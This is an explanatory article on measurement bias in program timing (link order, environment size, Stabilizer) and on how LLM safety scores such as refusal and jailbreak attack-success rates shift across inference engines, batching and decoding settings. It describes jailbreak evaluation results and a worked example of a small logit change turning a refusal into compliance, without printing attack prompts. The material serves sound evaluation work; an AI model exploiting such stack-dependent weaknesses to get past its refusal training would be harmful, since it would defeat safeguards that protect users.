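# Measurement bias from build flags and link order, and whether AI safety scores survive a change of inference stack

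## Program timings, safety scores and the setups that produce them

Measurement bias is an error that an experimental setup introduces in the same direction on every run, so averaging over many runs does not remove it. Researchers who time computer programs have documented it in detail, and researchers who test language models for safety now face something similar. Both groups have to measure the thing they study together with the setup that runs it. Source code has to be turned into a running program before anyone can time it, and a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, need hardware and software to produce an answer that can be scored.

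*Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) tested 33 link orders for the Perl interpreter in SPEC CPU2006, a standard collection of programs for timing computers. Link order is the order in which compiled files are joined into a program, and changing it doesn't affect what the program does. The choice of order alone could still make a more aggressive compiler setting look like a 7% slowdown or an 8% speedup.

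In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. They sent it the same harmful requests through several inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate text. With identical weights, the share of attacks that succeeded was 8.9 percentage points higher on the least resistant engine than on the most resistant.

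### From source code to a running program

A compiler translates each source file into an object file, which holds machine instructions and data. Build flags control how it does this. In GCC, a widely used C compiler, -O2 turns on a standard set of optimisations and -O3 a more aggressive set. The object files cannot run yet, because code in one file refers to functions in another and the code and data have no final addresses.

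According to CentOS's *ld, the GNU Linker*, the linker resolves references between object files, groups similar sections together and arranges for each section to load at the right place in memory. The linker can move a section to another address, but the section keeps its length and the order of its bytes. Link order, the order in which the compiled files go into the program, therefore determines which section comes first and where each later one starts. It is usually the order in which the build script lists the files. Red Hat (2024) shows that a developer can also control the order of individual functions by compiling with an option that gives each function its own section and then telling the linker how to sort the sections.

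When a program starts, the operating system places its code and data in memory and sets aside a region, called the stack, for the local variables of running functions. The addresses of the code, data and stack make up the program's memory layout. Moving a function to a new address does not change what it computes, but it can change how fast it runs, because processors use shortcuts that depend on addresses.

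Code placement affects speed partly through the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used instructions and data. The cache stores them in fixed-size lines, commonly of 64 bytes, and in the simplest design each address can go into only one slot. If such a cache holds 32,768 bytes, two functions that call each other in a loop and sit exactly 32,768 bytes apart compete for the same slots, and each call evicts the other function's code from the cache. Shifting one of them by its own length lets both fit. Scales (1998), in *Efficient Dynamic Procedure Placement*, attributed a large fraction of instruction-cache misses in commercial programs such as database servers to such conflicts. Position within a line also matters. A 48-byte loop that starts on a line boundary fits in one 64-byte line, but the same loop starting 32 bytes later needs two. Mytkowicz and colleagues found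 that the speed of one benchmark on a simulated processor depended on whether a single busy loop fitted in a line.

The other shortcut is the branch predictor, which guesses which way the program will go at each "if" or loop test so that the processor can begin the next instructions early. A wrong guess wastes that work. Predictors typically keep past outcomes in a small table and look up each branch by part of its address, so two branches certain distances apart share an entry and corrupt each other's history. Curtsinger and Berger (2013) argue in *STABILIZER* that the usual method of timing a program before and after a change is unsound, because caches and branch predictors make speed depend on the program's exact memory layout.

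### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The engine picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Sampling draws the token at random with these probabilities. Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always takes the most probable token.

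Suppose a model receives a harmful request, and the two leading candidates for the first word of its answer are "Sorry", with a logit of 5.02, and "Sure", with 5.00. If every other word is far less likely, sampling at temperature 1 picks "Sorry" about 50.5% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks it. Now suppose a second setup rounds its arithmetic differently, which raises the logit for "Sure" by 0.03. The chance of sampling "Sorry" falls only to 49.8%, but greedy decoding now always picks "Sure". Because each later token depends on the earlier ones, this can turn a refusal into a full answer. Testers often choose greedy decoding (temperature zero) to make results repeatable, but it removes only the randomness of sampling, as Verma (2026) points out in *Inference for Reasoning Models*.

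### The layers of the inference stack

The inference stack is everything between a model's weights and its text. From the chip upwards, it consists of:

1. Hardware, usually a GPU, a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once.
2. Kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication.
3. Numerical precision, the number of bits for each weight and each intermediate result. Sixteen is common. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, for example 4.
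4. The inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, which chooses the kernels, manages memory and runs the loop that adds one token after another.
5. Batching. A server processes several requests together in one pass, and that set of requests is a batch. A stack has batch invariance if a request's result does not depend on how many others share its batch.
6. Default settings, among them the template that wraps the user's text in the markers the model saw in training, any penalty on repeated words, and the cap on the length of an answer.

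The last layer can affect scores far more than the others, though it sounds trivial. Verma ran one model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a cap of 8 tokens and again with a cap of 1,024. Accuracy was 0.08% with the shorter cap and 93.18% with the longer one, because the shorter cap cut off nearly every answer before it reached a number.

Switching engines tends to change several layers at once, which makes the cause of a difference hard to identify. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares several ways of running the same models against a plain reference. One uses the reference's engine and weights and differs only in how it handles the prompt. Another, vLLM, runs the same model at the same 16-bit precision, so its kernels are the most likely cause of any difference. A third, Ollama, uses weights converted to another file format, a different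 template and different tokenization, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### How testers make a safety score

Testers collect prompts, run the model on each, have a judge label every answer, and report the share of answers with a given label. Some prompts may be jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's training to refuse.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to help with. A high rate is good on harmful prompts but bad on harmless ones that look dangerous. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts for which the model gives the harmful help requested. The two rates need not add up to 100% on the same prompts, because an answer can be too garbled to help without being a refusal. The pass rate, a more general measure, is the share of prompts whose answers meet the test's criterion.

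The judge may be a set of rules that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", a second language model with grading instructions, or a person. Its errors directly affect the score. The scoring rule matters even in mathematics, where the right answer is not in dispute. Verma applied three rules for locating the final number to the same fixed set of answers and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. Refusals are harder to recognise than numbers. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether refusals change with the batch and reviewed by hand 63 cases that automatic scoring had marked as changed. Only 17 were real changes of behaviour. Most of the others were artefacts, such as a refusal worded differently. A single reviewer classified the cases, so the figure of 17 also depends on judgement, but the correction is large enough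 to show that automatic labels need checking when the effect under study is small.

A language model used as a judge also runs on an inference stack, so a fair comparison of two engines requires grading both sets of answers with the same judge on the same setup.

### Bias and noise

Repeated timings of the same program differ slightly because the operating system interrupts it or the processor warms up. Averaging reduces this noise. In *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis*, Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues (2008) distinguish it from systematic error, which repeated runs cannot reveal. Link order causes systematic error. Each order gives nearly the same time on every run, but different orders give different times. The newsletter *Musings on computer systems* uses "instability" for such behaviour, which is technically deterministic but depends on details that nobody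 meant to vary.

A language model's score can also depend on the inference library. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve random seeds under greedy decoding. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.23% with the transformers library, their reference, and 74.30% with Ollama. Neither score varied across the seeds to two decimal places, so a tester who had only Ollama could have repeated the run many times without discovering the difference of roughly ten points.

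Model weights have no score until an inference stack runs them, so no engine gives the true score, although an engine can still be misconfigured. The bias arises when scores from different stacks are compared. It does harm when someone tests model X on one engine and model Y on another and attributes the whole gap to the models, or when someone assumes that a laboratory's refusal rate also applies to a service that runs the same weights on other software.

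### Flips, churn and shift

Comparing only the overall refusal rates of two setups can miss most of what changed between them. Suppose testers give one model the same 400 harmful prompts on inference engines A and B, and a judge labels each answer as a refusal or compliance.

| | B refuses | B complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 296 | 24 | 320 |
| A complies | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

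A flip is a change in the label of one prompt's answer between the two setups. Here, 24 of the 400 prompts flip to compliance and 16 flip to refusal. Churn is the share of prompts that flip in either direction, which is (24 + 16) / 400, or 10%. Shift is the change in the overall compliance rate after opposite flips cancel, which is (24 − 16) / 400, or 2 percentage points, from 20% to 22%. If 20 prompts had flipped each way, the shift would have been zero and the churn still 10%.

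Changes in individual answers often cancel out in the overall score. Verma turned on prefix caching, which speeds up inference by reusing stored computation when prompts begin with the same text, and found that one model's accuracy on GSM8K changed by only 0.1 points on average. About 1.5% of the questions went from right to wrong, and about 1.4% went from wrong to right.

Is a shift of 2 points evidence that engine B makes the model more compliant? The obvious method treats 20% and 22% as results from two separate samples, and it is wrong here, because both engines answered the same 400 prompts. A prompt that is easy to refuse on A is usually easy to refuse on B. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947 for paired data of this kind. It ignores the 360 prompts on which the engines agree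 and asks whether the flips lean one way by more than chance would explain. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 16)² / (24 + 16) = 64 / 40 = 1.6

If flips in both directions were equally likely, this number would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The value here is 1.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. The exact version of the test treats the 40 flips as tosses of a fair coin, which would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. The test therefore provides no convincing evidence that the engine makes the model more likely to comply.

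Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Treating the two rates as separate samples gives a standard error of about 2.9 points for their difference. The paired calculation, the square root of churn divided by the number of prompts, gives 1.6. Kübler and colleagues calculate that in cases typical of optimised models, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, enough to make a real decline look like chance.

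A result of "not significant" does not show that the engines are equivalent. A split of 27 to 13 would have crossed the threshold, and so would the original percentages on 1,000 prompts, where 60 flips against 40 give a statistic of 4.0. The result also doesn't rule out the churn, since forty labels did change. If both engines repeat their outputs exactly, the same 24 prompts will get compliance from engine B again, but it is uncertain whether other prompts of the same kind would lean the same way. If the engines do not repeat exactly, some of those flips might have occurred without a switch. Kübler and colleagues observe that flips often occur even when nobody has optimised the model, so a churn of 10% needs to be compared with a baseline, which can be measured by running engine A twice with the same prompts and the same judge and counting the flips.

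## Experiments on link order, environment size and compiler flags

In their 2009 experiments, Mytkowicz and colleagues focused on link order and the size of the Unix environment, two setup details that should not affect a program's speed. The environment is a block of text settings, such as the user's name and home directory, that every program receives when it starts.

They asked an ordinary question for compiler researchers: does gcc's -O3 make programs faster than -O2? They expressed the answer as a ratio of processor cycles:

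speedup of -O3 = cycles with -O2 / cycles with -O3

A speedup of 1.05 means that the -O2 build needed 5% more cycles. A value below 1 means that -O3 made the program slower.

Mytkowicz and colleagues timed the 12 C programs in SPEC CPU2006, among them perlbench (the Perl interpreter), the compression program bzip2, a chess program and a video encoder. Each run took between 1.3 seconds and almost three minutes. Most of the results come from a workstation with an Intel Core 2 processor. They repeated parts of the work on an older Pentium 4 and on m5, a processor simulator. The m5 model they used is called O3CPU, where "O3" stands for out-of-order execution, not the compiler flag -O3.

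The team also followed the usual advice for careful timing. The machines were nearly idle, used only local disks and had as few environment variables as possible. They also switched off a Linux security feature that moves the stack to a random address on every run. In all, they ran each program 5,940 times, which took 12 days for the slowest one.

### Link order

For the link-order experiment, the team compiled perlbench with its object files linked in 33 different orders: the makefile's default, alphabetical, and 31 random orders. For each order, they ran the -O2 and -O3 versions five times.

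The paper gives two slightly different ranges for the speedup of -O3. One passage gives 0.92 to 1.10, and another gives a spread of 0.15, the source of the 7% slowdown and 8% speedup quoted earlier. In both, the order of the files determined whether -O3 helped or hurt performance. The confidence intervals around each point were narrow. Some random orders gave a larger speedup than both the default and alphabetical orders, so neither is a safe reference.

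Using the same link order for both versions doesn't cancel the effect, because -O3 changes the length of many functions. For example, it copies small functions into their callers and unrolls some loops. When a function gets longer, the functions after it start at later addresses, so the two builds still have different memory layouts. The busiest loop may be in a good position in one build and a bad position in the other.

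The simulator's source code is public, so Mytkowicz and colleagues could look for the cause there. In the simulator, bzip2's speed depended on whether one busy loop fitted into a cache line, and its speedup from -O3 ranged from 0.8 to 1.1 with link order. When the loop fitted, the simulated processor held it in its instruction queue and stopped fetching it from the cache. The real Core 2 has a similar feature, the loop stream detector, but they could not confirm that it was responsible. Intel had not published the detector's full workings, the chip had no counter for it, and nobody could turn it off to see whether the differences went away.

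### Environment size

Linux loads the environment into memory before the stack, so a longer environment moves the start of the stack and the local variables of every running function. The team varied the environment's size by lengthening an environment variable that the program never used, 63 bytes at a time, up to about 4,000 bytes.

The speedup of -O3 on perlbench varied between 0.91 and 1.07 as the environment grew, with no trend. The most sensitive program was lbm, a fluid simulation, which ranged from 0.88 to 1.09. It is easy to change the environment size by accident. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* (2014) gives the example of two people who run the same binaries on the same machine under user names of different lengths, and treats this as worse than link order because neither would think of a login name as part of the experiment.

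The table gives results for all the programs. The spread is the difference between a program's highest and lowest speedup, and the median is over all programs.

| What varied | Processor and compiler | Median spread | Programs with speedups on both sides of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link order | Core 2, gcc | 0.02 | 5 or 6 of 12 |
| Link order | Core 2, Intel's compiler | 0.03 | 10 of 12 |
| Link order | Pentium 4, gcc | 0.08 | 9 of 9 |
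| Environment size | Core 2, gcc | 0.01 | 4 of 12 |
| Environment size | Core 2, Intel's compiler | 0.006 | 6 of 12 |
| Environment size | Pentium 4, gcc | 0.04 | 6 of 9 |

(The paper names five programs for the first row and later counts six.)

Perlbench and lbm are therefore extreme cases. On the Core 2, the result for the typical program changed by only one or two percent, which matters when measuring a small optimisation but hardly matters for one that doubles a program's speed. Compiler research mostly studies small optimisations, though. The median speedup in the papers that Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed was 10%, and the larger swings can be that big.

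The researchers found more bias with Intel's compiler than they had expected, since they assumed the chip's own maker would write a compiler that places code to suit the chip. They also found that the best link order for perlbench on the Pentium 4 was not the best on the Core 2, so a company that ships finished programs can't search for a good order once and rely on it everywhere.

### From an unused variable to extra cycles

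To isolate the effect, Mytkowicz and colleagues wrote a program with a single loop that runs 65,536 times and adds a step value to three counters on each pass. Changing the environment size often altered the program's running time by about 33%, and in one case by almost 300%.

The counters have fixed addresses, while the step value is a local variable and sits on the stack. Because the team compiled this program without optimisation, every addition reads the step value from memory and writes a counter back. A likely path from the environment to the cycle count is as follows, with invented addresses and an invented delay:

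1. Someone makes an unused environment variable 16 bytes longer.
2. The stack starts 16 bytes lower. The step value moves from address 0x7fffe030 to 0x7fffe020, while one of the counters stays at 0x601020.
3. In the loop, the processor wants to read the step value before it has finished an earlier write to the counter. It has to check whether the two addresses are the same, because the read would then need the new value.
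4. The processor saves time by comparing only part of each address. The last three hexadecimal digits are now 020 in both, so it wrongly concludes that the read depends on the write, and holds the read back.
5. If the wait costs five cycles on each pass, the loop takes 327,680 cycles longer. It does so on every run in that environment.

The shortcut in steps 3 and 4 is a documented feature of modern processors. Islam, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) describe how predictions based on partial addresses create false dependencies between reads and writes that stall the processor. Lemire (2018) explains that Intel processors may compare only the lowest 12 bits, so addresses a multiple of 4,096 bytes apart appear to match, which Intel calls 4K aliasing. He measured a 50% slowdown with arrays whose size and alignment triggered it. Only a few stack positions in every 4,096 bytes would produce a false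 match, which fits the single very large spike in the small program.

The evidence for perlbench is more direct. The team compared the environment sizes with the fastest and slowest runs, recording all 340 hardware events that their tools could count on the Core 2. The counts differed by more than 25% for 42 events. One stood out with a tenfold increase, the count of reads that were delayed by earlier writes or for other reasons.

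That evidence is strong but circumstantial. The processor could not report which instructions had caused the blocked reads, so the team could not tie those reads to particular variables on the stack. They called the explanation probable. *Analyzing Contextual Bias of Program Execution on Modern CPUs* (2013), a master's thesis, supports it with results from a newer chip, Intel's Ivy Bridge. The thesis traces bias from link order and environment variables to the loop stream detector and to 4K aliasing, the two mechanisms the 2009 team had suspected.

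### Why more runs and more programs did not help

A simple model shows why repetition fails. Write a measured speedup as

y = μ + b + e

where μ is the average speedup over all the setups of interest, b is the amount by which the chosen setup raises or lowers it, and e is the noise of a single run. Averaging n runs in one setup shrinks the noise by a factor of √n but leaves the whole of b in place.

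Suppose the setup bias b has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across setups, and the run-to-run noise e has one of 0.5 points. Fifteen runs in a single setup give a typical error of √(3² + 0.5²/15), or about 3.0 points. One run in each of fifteen setups gives √((3² + 0.5²)/15), or about 0.8 points. The second plan is almost four times as accurate with the same number of runs. The first plan also produces a very narrow confidence interval, which makes the biased figure look more trustworthy than it is.

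The Linux feature that the team switched off starts the stack at a random address on every run, which turns much of the effect of environment size into noise that averaging can reduce. Fixing the address makes results easier to repeat but also fixes b at one value.

Mytkowicz and colleagues found that averaging over many programs did not remove the bias. Researchers also hope it will, because a layout that suits one program may not suit another. The team averaged the speedup of -O3 over their whole set of programs in each of 66 setups, and the average still varied by 7%. Variation that large requires the speedups of several programs to shift in the same direction at once. Because the typical program's speedup changed little on the Core 2, a few sensitive programs probably account for most of the variation. Adding more programs of the same kind would not necessarily help. The team thinks that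 a suite has to be diverse, and that merging existing collections would only make it bigger.

### Setup randomization

If one setup gives a biased answer, a researcher can average over many, which Mytkowicz and colleagues call setup randomization. For perlbench, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes to get 484 setups, and ran the -O2 and -O3 versions three times in each. They compared the two versions' times with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. The estimated speedup was 1.007 ± 0.003 (95% confidence interval).

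Compiling with -O3 made perlbench 0.7% faster on average, while changing the link order could move the result by many times that amount. Someone who builds the program once gets one layout by chance, and that layout may well affect its speed more than the choice between -O2 and -O3.

The figure first appeared in the technical report of 2008, where Mytkowicz and colleagues called the method "variant generation". They read the ratio of 1.007 as a slowdown in that report, but the 2009 reading is correct, because a ratio above 1 means that the -O2 version took more cycles. The confidence interval may be too narrow. An ordinary t-test treats the 484 setups as independent, but they reuse the same 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes. If link order causes most of the variation, the experiment has closer to 22 independent samples, and the true uncertainty is larger than 0.003. Curtsinger and Berger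 later used their tool Stabilizer to compare -O3 with -O2 on a wider set of programs.

Setup randomization covers only the details that the experimenter thinks to vary. Factors unrelated to memory layout can also affect a program's running time. The 2009 paper points out that room temperature can affect clock speed. The order of the trials can matter too, because one test can leave caches, files or system settings in a state that changes the result of the next. In *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues ran 25 benchmarks on more than 1,700 servers over nine months, using both fixed and random orders, with a fresh copy of the operating system before each series. The order could shift performance by 50% or more, and it could have altered the conclusion in 72% of the cases they examined. A researcher who randomized link order but always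 ran the old version before the new one would have missed this effect.

### Causal analysis

The other method tests an explanation. The researcher changes the supposed cause, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and checks whether the effect changes as predicted.

Mytkowicz and colleagues tested their claim that environment size affects a program's speed because it moves the stack. They forced the stack to start at the same address each time, then varied the environment by up to 4,096 bytes. For every program except perlbench, the speedup from -O3 no longer changed with environment size, as expected if the stack's position was the cause.

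Perlbench, the program the team had studied most, still varied, so the explanation was wrong or incomplete for that program. The team found that perlbench copies its environment at startup into the heap, the area of memory where programs keep data they create as they run. A longer environment therefore moved the heap data as well. When the team also fixed the start of the heap, environment size had a much smaller effect, and the remaining effect came from the stack.

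In one example from the 2008 report, the measuring tool caused the bias. Mytkowicz and colleagues were counting hardware events, such as cache misses, and noticed that programs seemed to change speed when the team counted more kinds of event. For the video encoder h264ref, the highest and lowest results differed by 0.20. The tool received its list of events through environment variables, so a longer list also made the environment larger. When the team padded the variables to a constant length and repeated the measurements, the differences almost disappeared, which showed that they came from the environment's size rather than from the counting.

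*How to benchmark* (Scherer, 2026) describes a recent case of the same reasoning. Two implementations of a data structure should have been equally fast, but one was perhaps 10% faster. Scherer's team suspected code alignment. To test this, they built 16 copies of the benchmark that differed only in irrelevant constants, added to shift the code. The operations were very short, typically a handful of memory reads, so a small delay in each made up a large share of the total time.

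Causal analysis takes more work and more knowledge of the program than randomization. It also doesn't produce a corrected measurement. Fixing the stack at one address shows that the address matters, but the result still depends on which address was chosen. But causal analysis can expose a wrong explanation, which an average over 484 setups can't do.

### The size of the effect then and now

The 2008 and 2009 studies differ on whether link order or environment size has the larger effect. In the 2008 study, run mostly on a Pentium 4, it was typically environment size. For example, the speedup of -O3 on h264ref went from 0.99 to 1.21 as the environment grew. In the 2009 study, link order had the larger effect on both processors. Differences in design do not clearly explain this change. The number of link orders tried rose from 10 to 33, and the gap between the highest and lowest result tends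 to grow with the number of setups. But the number of environment sizes also rose, from about 22 to about 65, although the largest environment shrank from 8,192 bytes to about half that.

In 2009 the median spread from link order was four times as large on the Pentium 4 as on the newer Core 2. But in the 2008 data, perlbench varied more on a Xeon from the Core generation (0.96 to 1.07) than on the Pentium 4 (0.99 to 1.03). Whether a newer chip is less sensitive seems to depend on the program.

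Later measurements, such as Scherer's gap of perhaps 10%, show that the effect has not disappeared. They use other programs and other ways of shifting the code, so they form no clear trend. Newer processors have also made it harder to predict how fast code will run. Poirier, Rohou and Serrano (2025), in *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers*, tested an optimisation in a compiler that translates JavaScript into C. It removed up to two memory reads when a program looked up a property of an object, but it brought no speedup, apparently because the processor already handled that pattern well. In their view, caches, speculation and similar techniques make it difficult for compiler writers to know which code is most efficient.

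Memory layout also affects run time on small processors. *DeTRAP* (2024) presents a defence for embedded RISC-V chips against attacks that overwrite a function's return address. Repeated runs varied in time by less than 0.1%, but changing the memory layout altered the time by 1% or more. A program with all the protections could even run faster than one with none, although it executed more instructions, so the timings alone could wrongly suggest that the protections speed programs up.

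To deal with this, the developers linked each version in 100 layouts and compared the fastest protected build with the fastest unprotected one. The 2009 experiments instead averaged over setups, which estimates the result for an arbitrary build. The best of 100 estimates what each version can achieve after a search for a good layout, so it suits a manufacturer willing to do that search but may mislead others.

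Differences between builds can also come from software bugs rather than the processor's shortcuts. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* reports differences of up to 7% on one benchmark between ten builds of a Java virtual machine compiled from the same source. The cause was a bug in the code that arranges the program in memory. The bug had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, but it could be fixed.

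Researchers disagree somewhat about whether developers can avoid the effect. The 2009 team called it unpredictable, but the 2013 thesis on Ivy Bridge disputes this in part, since someone who knows the mechanism can look for the conditions that trigger it. Avoiding address aliasing made one routine in ATLAS, a highly optimised linear algebra library, more than 30% faster in some cases. This works for a short routine, where an expert can examine each memory access. Simple remedies look weaker for whole programs. A developer who reported *Issue 148042* to the LLVM compiler project in 2025 had tried the compiler flags that align functions and loops to regular boundaries, and found them ineffective.

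Tool builders have mostly turned to randomization instead. *Add a --shuffle-sections=seed option to lld* (respindola, 2020) gave LLVM's linker an option to put sections in random order, citing the 2009 paper as the inspiration. The DeTRAP developers used this option to produce their layouts. The benchmark suite for the Go programming language also randomizes the order of functions, so that differences in alignment average out.

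In *RFC*, a proposal to LLVM's developers, a Google engineer objects that completely shuffling a program's functions can slow it down and introduce a new bias. Compilers normally keep functions from the same source file together, and functions placed together often run together, but a complete shuffle scatters them. The engineer proposes keeping the order and inserting small random gaps, as if some functions had grown a little in a later version of the program. The engineer acknowledges that the gaps also introduce some bias and expects it to be smaller than the bias from shuffling, but gives no measurements of either. Collingbourne (2024), in *ELF*, added the option of inserting gaps to the linker.

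## Randomising memory layout to isolate the effect of an optimisation

Mytkowicz and colleagues needed 484 setups to get one unbiased figure for perlbench, even though they varied only link order and environment size. Curtsinger and Berger's tool, Stabilizer, moves functions, stack frames and heap objects to random addresses while the program runs, so that a single run passes through many layouts.

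### One binary as one sample

Suppose a developer times a program 100 times, changes the source code, and times the new version another 100 times. Curtsinger and Berger argue that these 200 runs give only two samples. The runs of each binary measure the speed of one memory layout precisely, but they don't show how the same source code would perform in another. The change to the code also changes the layout, because adding one local variable or allocating heap objects in a different order can move much of what follows in memory. In their tests, changing the link order alone made a program up to 57% slower.

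Applying the earlier model, y = μ + b + e, to the running times of both versions, with b as the effect of layout, gives

y_new − y_old = (μ_new − μ_old) + (b_new − b_old) + (e_new − e_old)

Running the same two builds more times reduces run-to-run noise, but not the difference caused by their memory layouts. If an optimisation makes a program 1% faster on average, layout might still change the speed of any one build with a standard deviation of 2%. When the two builds' layouts are unrelated, the difference between their effects has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8%. Assuming a normal distribution, the optimised build will be slower in about 36% of such comparisons.

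Even a small edit can change the layout enough that the two layout effects don't nearly cancel. When Poirier and colleagues added unexecuted code to their benchmarks, running times changed by about 5% in either direction.

*Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (Kalibera and Jones, 2020) applies the same argument to compilation. Some compilers produce a different binary each time from the same source, and even variable and method names can affect where code ends up. If compilation adds such variation, the researcher has to repeat the compilation as well as the runs.

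### How Stabilizer moves a running program

Stabilizer consists of an extra compiler pass, which makes functions movable, and a library that runs alongside the program. It moves functions as follows:

1. At startup, it writes a trap, an instruction that interrupts the program, over the beginning of each function.
2. The first call to a function triggers the trap. Stabilizer copies the function to a random address and puts a table beside it with the addresses of the functions and global variables it uses.
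3. It replaces the trap with a jump to the copy, so later calls run without interruption.
4. Every 500 milliseconds it sets the traps again, and the next call to each function creates a new copy elsewhere.
5. It deletes an old copy once no unfinished call still has to return to it.

Stabilizer randomises the stack by inserting a gap of random size, up to 4,096 bytes, before each function call. It randomises the heap by keeping a pool of 256 free slots for each size of object and picking one at random whenever the program allocates memory. It can't move objects already on the heap, because C programs store their addresses directly. A program that allocates one large array at the start therefore keeps that array in the same place for the whole run.

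Stabilizer goes further than the 2009 method. It places every function independently, and the experimenter doesn't have to know in advance which details of the setup affect the layout. In the 2009 method, changing the link order moves whole files, and a function that grows still shifts everything after it. Changing the environment size moves the start of the stack but not the distances between stack frames.

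### Why run times become roughly normal

A program might take 15 seconds in nine out of ten memory layouts and 18 seconds, or 20% longer, in the tenth. If each run uses a single random layout, the run times will form two clusters, at 15 and 18 seconds, rather than a normal distribution.

Stabilizer splits the same work into about 30 stretches of half a second, each with a new layout. On average, three of them are slow, and each slow stretch adds 0.1 seconds, so a typical run takes 15.3 seconds. The standard deviation of the run time is 0.1 × √(30 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.16 seconds. A run would take 18 seconds only if all 30 stretches were slow.

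This follows from the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately normal even if the individual quantities are not. Curtsinger and Berger consider 30 layouts usually enough. They extend the argument to programs with different phases, since each phase adds its own roughly normal total. The argument is weaker for programs that manage their own memory or work mainly on a few large arrays, because Stabilizer cannot randomize those well.

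If run times are roughly normally distributed, researchers can compare them with a t-test, or with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which extends the t-test to many programs at once. These tests usually need fewer runs to detect a given difference than tests that don't assume normality. Sampling many layouts is probably more important than normality, though. Kalibera and Jones note that ordinary run times often have several peaks and a long tail, but that t-tests can cope with some departures from normality. Timing many separately randomized binaries would also give a sound estimate of the average, but with more spread between runs.

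### Results on SPEC CPU2006

Curtsinger and Berger tested Stabilizer on 18 programs from SPEC CPU2006, using a dual-core Intel Core i3 computer. They left out five C++ programs that use exceptions, which Stabilizer did not support, and five Fortran programs that failed to build.

They ran each program 30 times with one random layout per run and 30 times with repeated re-randomization, then checked each set of results for normality with the Shapiro-Wilk test. Five of the 18 programs failed with a single layout per run, and two failed with re-randomization. One of those two, hmmer, had passed with a single layout. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one failure in 18 tests.

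Re-randomization significantly reduced the variance between runs for eight of the 18 programs and slightly increased it for two. If layout had been the main cause of variation in all 18, re-randomization should have reduced it in more of them, so something else was probably the main cause in some of the others.

The median overhead was 6.7% compared with runs where only the link order was random. Four programs slowed down by more than 30%, though none by as much as 40%. Most of the overhead came from scattering code and data over a larger range of addresses. Four programs ran slightly faster with their functions in random places, which suggests that their default layouts were a little worse than the median.

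Stabilizer's overhead is only approximately equal for the two versions of a program being compared, though the paper treats it as equal and argues that it therefore doesn't affect comparisons. Part of the overhead comes with each function call, and -O3 eliminates some calls by copying functions into their callers. It may therefore eliminate some of the overhead too, which would make -O3 look slightly better than it is.

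Curtsinger and Berger then compared LLVM's optimisation levels, first program by program and then across the whole suite with an ANOVA.

| Comparison | Programs with a significant change | Significantly slower | F for the suite | p-value for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -O2 against -O1 | 17 of 18 | 3 | 3.235 | 0.090 |
| -O3 against -O2 | 9 of 18 | 3 | 1.335 | 0.264 |

In tests of individual programs, -O2 made a clear difference, usually an improvement. The results for -O3 were mixed, and bzip2, gobmk and zeusmp became slower. Curtsinger and Berger added the ANOVA because, with 36 separate tests at the 5% level, about two would come out significant even if the optimisations did nothing. They concluded that the effect of -O3 over -O2 was "indistinguishable from random noise". But across the suite, the effect of -O2 also misses the usual 5% threshold and is significant only at the 10%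 level, so the contrast between -O2 and -O3 is less sharp than the paper's abstract suggests.

It may seem odd that -O3 significantly changed half of the programs and yet had no significant effect overall. The explanation lies in what counts as noise. The published p-values match a test that uses one average difference per program, in which case F is the square of

t = d / (s / √18)

where d is the average difference over the 18 programs and s is the standard deviation of their individual differences. The "noise" in this test is mostly disagreement between programs, because 30 runs of each had already averaged out much of the variation between runs. Some programs gained from -O3 and others lost, and the results varied too much to establish an average gain.

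### What a non-significant result means

The null hypothesis is that -O3 makes no difference on average. A p-value of 0.264 means that if this were true, a result at least as large as the measured one would occur about 26% of the time. It does not mean there is a 26% chance that -O3 does nothing.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. With an F of 1.335, the measured average difference is about 1.16 times its standard error, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.8 to 2.8 times the measured difference. The data are compatible with no average effect, a small loss, or a gain almost three times as large as the measured one. Curtsinger and Berger say that a failure to reject may mean that the experiment needs more runs or more programs. More programs would probably help most here, because the results differed so much across the 18 tested.

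Kalibera and Jones also object to significance tests because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough measurements, which are easy to collect in computing. They recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference has to be to matter, then reporting a confidence interval for the ratio of the two running times. If only differences above 3% matter, an interval of 1.04 to 1.07 shows a relevant change. An interval of 0.99 to 1.01 shows that any difference is too small to matter, which a non-significant test result cannot show. In their survey of papers published in 2011, 71 of the 90 that measured running times ignored uncertainty altogether.

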